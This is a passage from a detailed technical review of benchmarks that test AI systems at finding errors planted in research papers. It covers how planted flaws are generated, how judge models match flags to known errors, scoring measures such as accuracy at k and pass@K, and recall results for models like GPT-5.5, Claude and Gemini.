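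They tested how well eight models detected errors in corrupted copies of the 46 papers from one of the conferences. GPT-5 had the highest recall in a single pass, at 51.4%. When the models went through each paper section by section, with a shared summary of the whole paper, GPT-5's recall rose to about 62%.

In PaperAudit-Bench, GPT-5's errors were the easiest of the eight sets to find. The checkers caught 62% of them on average, compared with 43% of Grok 4's. In FLAWS, GPT-5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's, but only after a filter had rejected most of them. The filter therefore seems the more likely reason for FLAWS's difficulty, though this isn't conclusive because the prompts also differed.

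Tu and colleagues also noticed that models were often more precise on errors they had written themselves. A benchmark whose errors were all written by one model may therefore favour that model. To correct for this, Tu and colleagues averaged results over errors written by eight models, and Xi and colleagues excluded each model's results on its own errors from their overall ranking.

### Does a flaw change the review?

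Many tools produce a review rather than a list of errors. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether a planted flaw makes any difference to such a review. They treat a paper's argument as a chain, in which results support conclusions and conclusions support a finding. In 133 papers on AI and language processing, they had GPT-4o-mini map the chain and then break it in one of three ways:

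- It overstated a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.
- It added something to a conclusion that nobody had measured. In one paper, a 5% gain in accuracy acquired "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- It weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed, for example by changing a score of 0.907 to 0.807.

This gave 391 flawed copies. For comparison, the researchers also made 540 copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling or relocated tables. Human annotators judged that 90% of the flawed edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, although they agreed with each other only weakly on this point.

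Dycke and Gurevych then tested 12 reviewing set-ups in 2025, some using general models such as GPT-4.1 and others built specially for peer review. They compared the review of each altered copy with the review of the original on three measures: the number of aspects of soundness covered, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. None of the 12 set-ups showed a significantly larger change for the flawed copies than for those with harmless alterations on any measure.

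The null result could have meant that the measures were too crude, so the researchers simulated a reviewer that always noticed the flaw. It paraphrased the review of the original paper, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The measures easily detected the change. The average difference between flawed and harmless copies was 1.7 times the spread among the harmless ones, compared with at most 0.13 times for any real system.

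The simulated reviewer had an advantage, though, because its reviews of a paper were all paraphrases of one text, while real systems' reviews varied much more. Even when the edits were harmless, the two reviews shared only 27% to 57% of the points that either of them made, depending on the system. A brief, correct remark about the flaw could go undetected amid that much variation. The reviews may therefore have mentioned some of the flaws, but the experiment suggests that an editor could not have used these systems' scores or tone to tell a flawed paper from a sound one.

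### Errors that experts revise or write

Two benchmarks from 2026 rely more on human specialists. *Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScholScan, a set of 1,800 questions about 715 papers, mostly in the natural sciences and computer science. The errors fall into nine categories. In one example, a 200-microlitre sample that has been concentrated 200-fold supposedly represents about 20 millilitres of the original liquid, when the correct volume is 40 millilitres.

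Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the first drafts for ScholScan by inserting errors into accepted papers and by extracting errors that reviewers had pointed out in rejected conference submissions, so the benchmark isn't purely seeded. Ten experts reviewed 3,500 drafts, discarded 1,700 and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800, which left only 259 as Gemini had written them. This low share isn't directly comparable to the 90% to 97% validity of the FLAWS errors, because the experts were also correcting the questions, explanations and category labels.

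Each question names the kind of problem to look for and sometimes where to look, such as measurement problems in the methods section. However, the evaluation prompt in *Not Search, But Scan* says the paper may have no such problem and tells the model to report an error only if it is confident.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from extracted text, scored highest with 30.3 out of 100, and GPT-5 was second with 22.5. An answer gets zero unless it names the target error, and it loses points for incomplete evidence or reasoning and for unrelated objections. Three unrelated objections would reduce an otherwise perfect answer from 100 to 44, even if the objections were right. The scores don't measure recall, because a model could find far more than 30% of the errors and still score 30.

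In *SciReview* (ICML 2026), experts write both the research text and the errors. A specialist inserts a few conceptual mistakes into each text and explains why they are wrong. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could identify by looking up a fact. After testing the errors on several leading models, *SciReview* sorts them into a baseline tier and a harder one.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, 62%. When a single false positive disqualified a run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. Gemini lost at most 17 points, since no model's average recall was above 62%. The gap between GPT-5.4's 62% here and GPT-5's 39.1% on FLAWS doesn't measure progress, because the texts, errors and selection for difficulty all differ.

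### The choices a builder faces

| Benchmark | Who writes the errors | What they start from | Errors per copy | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah, 2023 | Researchers | An error devised for each paper | 1 | 13 short papers |
| Dycke and Gurevych, August 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Three ways to break an argument | 1 | 391 flawed copies of 133 papers |
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The paper's own claims | 1 | 713 altered papers |
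| Tu and colleagues, January 2026 | Eight models | Eight categories | More than 10 | 220 papers |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised by experts | Nine categories, partly from reviews | 1 target per question | 1,800 questions on 715 papers |
| *SciReview*, 2026 | Experts | Conceptual mistakes natural to the text | A small set | Expert-written research texts |

A fixed list of categories lets a builder include every kind of error and compare recall between them, but some errors may have little to do with the paper's main argument. Basing errors on the paper's own claims avoids this, but then the model and the filter determine the mix of error types. In the part of FLAWS that GPT-5 wrote, 179 of the 265 errors concern assumptions, algorithms or proofs. Neither method reproduces the mix in real papers, which nobody knows. Editing text also leaves out errors in images. Dycke and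 Gurevych changed captions but not figures, so their test has nothing like the duplicated figures in SPOT.

Putting several errors into each copy of a paper, rather than one, reduces the number of runs needed. It also raises the highest precision a model can reach, because more of its objections can match an inserted error. Precision figures from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

Errors in the same copy might also affect each other's detection, for instance if one blatant mistake makes the model more likely to flag other passages. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which plants several errors per copy in 15 papers, found that the chance of detecting an error did not depend measurably on how severe the others were. This result does not show whether the number of errors matters.

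The main advantage of generating errors automatically is scale. Automation also lets researchers rebuild a benchmark with new papers once models have trained on the old one. Teo and colleagues, who also generate errors automatically, add that a model can't look up an artificial error online, but a model with web access could still find the error by comparing the altered paper with the original, which is usually online. Texts that experts write specially for the test and keep offline don't have this weakness, but experts are slow and expensive, and their errors still have to be hard enough for current models.

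Deleting text is another way to make a test harder. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that the models caught them almost immediately. The benchmark became difficult only after its author also removed key passages, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Deletions test a different skill from insertions because the remaining text may contain no false statements. The model has to detect that the paper is missing information that a paper of its kind should report.

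## Deciding whether a flag matches a known error

To score a test against a list of known errors, a judge has to decide whether each flag matches an error on the list, such as whether "the bound in Lemma 9 looks too strong" is the same objection as "Lemma 9 is false". The score can depend heavily on how the judge decides. On the withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy used, for instance, o3's hit rate differed by about 30 percentage points depending on which of two judge models did the matching alone.

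### Three matching rules

On SPOT, the benchmark of errors that authors admitted, Son and colleagues count a flag as a match only if it gives the right location, such as the section, equation or figure, and GPT-4.1 judges that it describes the same error as the annotators' description. An objection to the right equation for a different reason counts as false. GPT-4.1 only compares the two descriptions and doesn't assess whether the objection is correct.

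For FLAWS, the benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, Xi and colleagues prompted models to quote passages containing errors. An error counts as found if the wording of any quotation closely matches a passage in the answer key, or if a judge model classifies the two as the same excerpt. A model could meet both criteria by quoting the whole paper, so the prompt allows at most ten quotations and limits their length.

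The third rule comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, in which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted errors in 30 recent preprints. Three judge models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) read each AI-written review alongside a record of the planted errors, and a majority vote decides whether the review caught each error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rechecks doubtful cases using the full PDF.

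Other researchers use variants of these rules. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests models on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. Its judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compares only the locations of the errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a study of AI reviews at the AAAI conference, also required its judge model to justify each verdict and cite the part of the review that supported it, so a person can audit a match without rereading the whole review.

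### Edit similarity, worked through

The word-matching test in FLAWS uses the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Xi and colleagues count these edits in words and divide by the length of the longer text:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed) / (words in the longer text)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a match, and chose that threshold by comparing scores with their own judgement on a few examples.

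Suppose the answer key for the black-plastic study contained this sentence:

"The reference dose for a 60-kilogram adult is 42,000 nanograms a day." (12 words)

and a model returned this:

"The reference dose is 42,000 nanograms per day." (8 words)

Turning the first into the second takes four deletions ("for a 60-kilogram adult") and one substitution ("per" for "a"). The similarity is 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58, so the error counts as found.

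Suppose the model had instead returned "The product of 7,000 and 60 is 420,000." This states exactly what is wrong, but it shares only "The" and "is" with the answer key. Turning one into the other would take ten edits, so the similarity would be about 0.17. The test works only for models that quote the paper, which the FLAWS prompt requires. It also can't score a flag about a deleted sentence, because there is nothing to quote.

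Quotations and answer-key passages often differ in length, so the software also compares each text with every run of consecutive sentences in the other and keeps the highest score. If a model quotes one sentence from a five-sentence answer-key passage, the similarity is 1, even if the error is in one of the other four sentences.

### The right passage for the wrong reason

Models tested on FLAWS are prompted to explain the errors they report, but neither matching test uses the explanations. The judge model is given only the quotations and the answer key, and is told not to evaluate whether anything is actually an error. A model can get credit for quoting the right passage even if it explains the error incorrectly.

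In the paper on collusion rings, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula that determines how much a reviewer's bid counts. The answer key contains the altered formula and five other passages that Gemini identified as affected, most of which report how many target papers the colluders obtained. If a model quoted one of these results because it thought 30% of the target papers was too small a share to call a success, it would get credit for finding the altered formula even though it hadn't noticed the formula.

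Grok 4 quoted the formula, with a similarity of 0.62. The judge model wrongly classified the quotation as not matching, so the error counted as found only because of the word-matching test. The scoring didn't depend on why Grok flagged the formula. It may have done so because a bid now adds too little, or because the formula was borrowed from a 2016 conference.

The table shows how the three rules should treat three possible flags on the black-plastic study, assuming that the judge models make no mistakes.

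| Flag | SPOT | FLAWS | Three-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the 42,000 and says it should be 420,000 | Match | Match | Match |
| Quotes the 42,000 and says the unit should be micrograms | No match | Match | No match |
| Says the dose should be 420,000 but cites the wrong section | No match | No match | Probably a match |

The FLAWS rule suits Xi and colleagues' purpose of directing human reviewers to passages worth checking. A reviewer who looks at the right sentence may see the real problem even if the model's complaint is mistaken. But a catch on FLAWS is weaker evidence than a catch on SPOT that the model understood the error.

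### More guesses and more runs

One common measure, *accuracy at k*, gives a model several chances at each error. It is the share of papers in which at least one of the model's first k flags matches the planted error. On FLAWS in autumn 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.0% with one flag, 30.0% with six and 39.1% with ten.

Accuracy at k cannot fall as k grows, and it can rise steeply even if each flag is unlikely to match a known error. If each flag independently has a 5% chance of matching, accuracy is 5% with one flag and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten.

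GPT-5's later flags were in fact worse than its first. Someone who checked only the first flag on each paper would find one planted error for every 11 flags. GPT-5 returned about 8.5 flags per paper on average, so checking all of them would mean reading about 22 flags for each planted error found. (Some of the others may have pointed to real errors that weren't in the answer key.)

*pass@K* is the share of known errors that a model catches in at least one of K runs. Son and colleagues repeatedly drew K of each model's eight SPOT runs at random and averaged the results. If a model caught an error in c of the eight runs, the chance that a random draw of K includes at least one of them is

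1 − C(8 − c, K) / C(8, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K runs from n. An error that the model caught only once in eight runs therefore counts as 12.5% caught at K = 1 and 50% caught at K = 4. An error that it caught twice goes from 25% to 79%. Errors that the model usually misses can thus contribute a lot to pass@4.

For o3 in April 2025, pass@1 was 18.4% and pass@4 was 37.8%, or about 17 and 34 of the 91 errors. About 6.1% of o3's flags matched a listed error, so a single run must have produced roughly 275 flags, and four runs about 1,100. That is about 16 flags per distinct error found in one run and 32 in four. The chance that any one flag matches stays at about 6%, because the extra runs are no more accurate than the first.

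*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* merges duplicate flags when it pools several runs, which leaves fewer to read. But merging can lower precision, here the share of flags that match a known error. This happens when correct flags recur across runs more often than incorrect ones, because merging then removes more of the correct ones. Recurrence could be evidence that a flag is right, but pass@K counts an error caught once the same as one caught in every run, so it doesn't use that evidence.

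### How well automatic matching agrees with people

People don't always agree on what counts as a match. To check their scoring, Xi and colleagues had pairs of graduate-level researchers judge whether the five models had found the planted errors in 29 papers. The two researchers in a pair disagreed in 32 of 285 cases, or 11%.

The researchers summarise this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

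alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The annotators chose "found" a little over a quarter of the time. Two people choosing at random at that rate would disagree in about 40% of cases, so 11% disagreement gives an alpha of roughly 0.72, close to the reported 0.73. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Xi and colleagues then compared the automatic verdicts with the human ones in the 253 cases where the annotators agreed.

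| | Automatic: found | Automatic: not found |
|---|---|---|
| People: found | 62 | 1 |
| People: not found | 6 | 184 |

For "found" verdicts, the automatic scoring rule had a precision of 0.91 (62 of 68) and a recall of 0.98 (62 of 63). The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports these figures and notes that they exclude 32 cases that people found hard to judge. Precision on all 285 cases may well be below 0.91. In the worst case, if the rule had wrongly marked all 32 as found, it would have been 0.62.

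An earlier pilot gives some support for this. It covered 190 cases from other papers and kept any disputed ones. The same rule had a precision of only 0.68 and a recall of 0.90, and it marked about 56 errors as found, while the researchers counted 42. Word matching alone had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.79, and the judge model alone had 0.63 and 0.62. Xi and colleagues combined the two because the combination came closest to their own judgements.

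If the rule overcounts as it did in the later check, GPT-5's benchmark score of 39.1% should be about 36%, and at the pilot's rate it should be about 29%. The later check is probably the better guide, because the pilot used papers from outside the benchmark and an older Claude model. In the pilot, though, the researchers also judged only whether the quoted excerpts corresponded to the planted error, so the pilot doesn't measure how often a model quoted the right passage for the wrong reason.

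The human check in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* is smaller. One author judged 132 cases on a single astrophysics paper without knowing the panel's decisions or which system had written each review. The author agreed with the panel on 127 (96%). In the other five, the panel had credited a catch that the author rejected, so the detection rate on this paper was 34.8% by the panel's verdicts and 31.1% by the author's.

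Both checks suggest that automatic matching slightly overcounts catches. In 11 of the 12 disagreements across the FLAWS check and this one, the automatic verdict counted a catch that people rejected. But the second check used only one annotator and one paper, so it doesn't show how much the panel's accuracy varies between papers or whether the annotator was right in those five cases.

### Why agreement among judges isn't accuracy

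Agreement among the panel's judges is much better documented. All three agreed in the first round on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts, so replacing one judge with another would seldom change a verdict. The verdicts could still be wrong, because the judges might all make the same mistake. For example, they might all credit any review that mentions the right equation, whether or not it identifies the error.

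Many of the verdicts were also easy. About a sixth concerned two small open-weight reviewing systems that caught almost nothing, and judges should easily agree when a review doesn't mention an error. Unanimous verdicts often had low confidence. About 35% of cases went to the second look, mostly for that reason rather than because of a split vote. The second look reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts, but it isn't an independent check, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already voted in the first round.

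Having an answer key probably explains much of the judges' agreement. When they compared reviews with a list of planted errors, the correlation between any two judges' votes was 0.90 to 0.93. The correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 for a similar panel that judged, without a key, whether general objections to unaltered papers were valid. High agreement on matching is therefore weak evidence of how well models can judge whether an objection is correct.

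Even when judges agree closely, the choice of judges can affect a comparison. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewing system, caught 70.6% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers in spring 2026, 9.3 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. When the researchers removed the Gemini judge and counted ties as misses, Skepthical's score fell to 63.3% and its lead to 2.6 points.

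### When one model family writes, finds and judges the errors

In one part of FLAWS, GPT-5 inserted the errors, removed those it rated too easy, selected the passages for the answer key and judged whether flags matched the known errors. It was also one of the five models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro had all the same roles in the other part.

This can distort scores in either direction. A model may plant the kinds of error it tends to check for, or more readily accept flags written in its own style, and either would raise its score. Discarding the errors it found in an earlier attempt would lower its score. A misconception that affects every step is harder to detect. If a model wrongly treats a condition as necessary for a theorem, it may "break" a paper by removing the condition, flag its absence when taking the test, and then confirm the match, even though the altered paper contains no error.

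The overall ranking by Xi and colleagues leaves out each model's results on the errors it wrote, but the headline 39.1% includes them. GPT-5 caught 44.0% of the errors Gemini wrote and 30.9% of its own, but the three models that wrote no errors also did worse on GPT-5's errors. Their accuracy on GPT-5's errors was 62% to 74% of their accuracy on Gemini's, and for GPT-5 the figure was 70%. These results show no clear advantage or penalty for GPT-5 from being tested on its own errors, though opposing effects could have cancelled out.

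Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether their judges favoured reviewing systems built on a model from the judge's own company. For eight systems built on one company's model, they compared the catch rate according to that company's judge with the rate according to the other two judges. The same-company judge's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower on the astrophysics papers and 0.2 points lower on the machine-learning papers, whereas favouritism would have made it higher.

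The test can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain style of review. Using models from three companies also didn't fully separate the roles, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, voted on whether the reviews had caught them, and was the only model to recheck the doubtful cases.

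## How much models catch, and what they miss

Four studies from 2026 planted errors in papers and measured how many the reviewing systems caught. The best system in each study caught between 64% and 81%. A single model's recall can vary far more than that depending on the prompt. On one set of papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the errors with a one-sentence prompt and 51% with detailed instructions.

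### Three models and three prompts

That result comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, in which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used a panel of three judge models. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July 2026. Both dates are after the training cutoff of every model they used.

Each paper had three altered copies. Each copy contained one citation error, one numerical error, one mathematical error and one general error, such as a contradiction between two sections. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. One subtle numerical error changed the top of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35 but left 0.34 in the body. A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 177 errors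 in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

Zubeldia and colleagues compared twelve reviewing systems. Six were single calls to one of three general models with one of two prompts. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report. The long prompt was 5,946 words of detailed instructions on what to check and how. An extra test used a 471-word prompt that only named the four kinds of error, with brief examples. The table shows the share of planted errors caught. Claude Code, in the last row, is Anthropic's coding agent, run here on Claude Opus 4.7.

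| System (2026) | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, 471 words | Astrophysics, 5,946 words | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, 471 words | Machine learning, 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
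| Claude Code | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the detection rates of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by about 50 percentage points in both fields. That prompt asks for a referee's report without mentioning errors, so much of the gap reflects what each model does when given such a request. Gemini caught 2.4% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics with this prompt and 40.5% with the 471-word prompt, which includes an instruction to check the mathematics. It was therefore able to find many of these errors but didn't check for them when given the shorter prompt.

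Longer instructions don't always help. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 did better with a 471-word prompt than with a 5,946-word one, though the shorter prompt also produced many more false alarms. On machine learning papers, it did better with the longer prompt. Each field has only 15 papers, so most of these scores are uncertain by 5 to 9 points either way.

### Running code and fetching the cited papers

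Claude Code could run programs and download papers from arXiv, which the single calls could not. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the PDF and answered without running any code, and it caught fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did in a single call. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and caught more errors than the single call, 61.0% to 53.3%. The gain came from errors that a script can check. Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the single call, and 71% of the mathematical ones, compared with 55%. On the machine-learning papers, which have fewer equations, the tools made no significant difference.

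Even with the long instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, though that is the only dependable way to catch some errors. For example, one astrophysics paper took a probability of 14.3% from an earlier study, and the altered copy gave it as 16.5%. A reader would have to know the earlier study or open it to catch the change.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, picks out up to 13 main claims per paper that rest on a reference, downloads the cited sources and has a model compare each claim with its source. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while none of the other eleven systems caught more than 26.7%.

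Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where it caught 53.3% of the citation errors and three systems without retrieval caught 58% to 60%. Part of the reason is that 14 of the 45 errors were ones that anyone familiar with the field could spot, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for about a quarter of the single models' improvement from astrophysics to machine learning, and they attribute the rest to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better. The estimate is rough because it depends on how Claude sorted the errors in a single pass.

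When Skepthical's citation check missed an error, it was usually because the system had not picked the affected claim for checking. The mathematics module, which uses algebra software, identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical's astrophysics reviews caught. Models reading the whole paper found most of the others.

Zubeldia and colleagues have an obvious interest in Skepthical's score, but they also published the comparison that makes it look least impressive. Skepthical caught 70.6% of all errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. One call to GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt caught 68.9% and 76.1%, and neither difference is statistically significant. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while the single call took about two minutes and cost $0.55 on average.

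### Subtle, clear and blatant errors

The three severity levels mostly describe how noticeable an error is. The next table shows average recall at each level, leaving out two small open-weight systems that caught almost nothing.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
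| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

For every type of error, the systems caught more blatant errors than subtle ones, but the trend is statistically significant only for citations in astrophysics and for citations, numbers and mathematics in machine learning.

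General errors break the pattern because the subtle ones are slips, such as "affect" for "effect". The clear ones include a method that contradicts the results and a mention of preliminary checks that the paper never reports. On the machine-learning papers, the systems caught 71% of the slips and 45% of the clear errors. Total recall therefore overstates how well the systems catch substantive errors, but not by much, since slips make up only about one in twelve of the planted errors.

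The citation figures are more worrying. In astrophysics, the systems missed about three quarters of the blatant citation errors. Blatant errors include reversals of the cited finding, such as changing an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays to a lower limit.

### Splitting up the work

A model can also read a paper in pieces. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks one passage at a time against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. They planted errors in 74 papers from eight arXiv subjects, including econometrics and genomics. They ran the two most expensive models on only 24 of the papers, and the table gives every model's recall on those 24.

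| Model (spring 2026) | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

With GPT-5.5, recall improved most on errors that depend on context. It rose from 67% to 85% on flaws in experimental design or analysis and from 67% to 83% on false claims. It barely changed, from 46% to 47%, on small edits to formulas, which a reader can often catch by looking at a single equation.

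GPT-5.5 also made many more comments through OpenAIReview, averaging about 22 per paper on a separate set of weaker conference papers, compared with about 7 with the single prompt. Two other reviewing systems, coarse and the commercial Reviewer3, report only their 5 to 10 highest-ranked comments, and neither caught more than 27% of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may understate the value of such systems. They also run the public version of OpenAIReview, which did best in their comparison.

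*Auditing AI peer reviewers* divides the work by type of error, while the system described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* divides it by aspect of the paper. That system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, reviewed each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review at the AAAI-26 conference in late 2025. It examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it.

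To test the system, its builders had GPT-5.4 plant 783 flaws in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. The full system caught 63.9%, and a single prompt caught 42.9%. Two people then independently checked 35 of the flaws to see whether a reviewer should raise them.

| Aspect with the planted flaw | Single prompt | Full system | Flaws both checkers thought worth raising |
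|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The system's recall was lowest on presentation and significance, where the checkers also found the fewest flaws worth raising. The system may have been right not to raise some of the flaws it missed, although seven flaws per aspect is too few to be sure. It also left out some flaws it had already found. The stage devoted to significance caught 53.3% of the flaws in that category, but the finished review mentioned only 44.8%.

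### Errors that consist of missing text

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, based on a list of 62 kinds of error. Some of his errors removed something from the paper, while most of those described so far added something wrong. He ran the papers through general models and two commercial tools between March and June 2026. The last column of the table shows how many comments each system made per error it caught.

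| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking on | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
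| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

With only 100 planted errors, a score of 71 is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the ranking of systems with similar scores means little. The systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments. Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors than the older Opus 4.6, but made about a quarter fewer comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning averaged 51 comments per paper, and nobody has checked how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors, so a few of the 100 may not be real flaws.

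Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration (a plan for the study that researchers file before collecting data) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that information, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

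A wrong statement usually conflicts with something else in the paper or with what the reader knows. In the black-plastic study, the figure 42,000 appeared beside the two numbers that contradicted it. A deletion may leave no such conflict. A reader has to think of the missing item unprompted, then search the whole paper to make sure it doesn't appear in other words. Litvak points to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models had to identify which parts of a document someone had removed. They did badly even with the original to compare against.

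Missing information is also weak evidence that something is wrong. Every paper leaves out most of what its authors did, and a study without a pre-registration statement may not have been pre-registered. A reviewer who objected to every gap would annoy readers. Nguyen and colleagues had a model sort 283 comments that OpenAIReview users had voted down, and it classified 43 as requests for detail that the paper could reasonably omit.

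Models may do better with omissions that reviewers in a field routinely complain about. In the AAAI test, the system caught 75.5% of evaluation flaws, a category that includes missing baselines (the rival methods that a new method should be compared with). But the category also includes misread data, so the figure doesn't show the rate for omissions alone.

### Pooling several models

Using several models helps if they miss different errors. Suppose two systems catch 80% and 91% of a set of errors, and their misses are independent. About 2% of the errors (0.20 × 0.09) would get past both, so the pair would catch about 98%. On the numerical errors in astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt had roughly these rates, and their catches overlapped hardly more than chance would predict.

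That degree of independence is unusual. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six systems and groups of systems on all the astrophysics errors, and the correlations between them ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54. Nguyen and colleagues pooled their six models under OpenAIReview and caught 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 caught alone. If the six had missed errors independently, the pool would have caught over 99%. Litvak's general models together caught 91 of his 100 errors, and the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. If the models and tools had missed errors independently at the rates in his table, less than one error would have gone uncaught, instead of seven. Some errors are hard for all the models, so adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping.

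Litvak also ran the general models three times on each paper, and the repeats found no additional errors. But on SPOT, o3 found about twice as many errors in four runs as in one. The difference may come from the models or their settings, since Litvak did not vary how much randomness the models used.

Using more models means reading more comments. Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's table made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and caught 93 errors. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning alone caught 71 errors with 512 comments. A reader would not need all eleven systems, because the number of errors caught levelled off quickly as Litvak added the most useful remaining system each time. Refine.ink added the most to the best single model, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5.

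### Why the scores do not share a scale

Litvak describes his results as very similar to those of Nguyen and colleagues. His system caught 71 of 100, and their best system caught 71.6%. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two tests have little in common beyond using GPT-5.5.

| Test | Papers | Errors per copy | Model behind the top score | Top recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 15 preprints | 4 | Several (Skepthical) | 70.6% |
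| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 15 preprints | 4 | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers in eight subjects | Several (20 was the target before filtering) | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* | 120 AI papers | 1 | GPT-5 | 63.9% |

Models can score very differently even on similar errors. Zubeldia and colleagues flipped signs and shifted indices in formulas, as did Nguyen and colleagues. GPT-5.5 caught between 74% and 91% of the mathematical errors in the first study, depending on field and prompt, but at most 47% of the formula edits in the second. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models with reasoning turned off and counted a catch only if the comment quoted the altered passage. They also put more errors into each copy of a paper. Any of these differences could have lowered the score,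 and the published results can't separate their effects.

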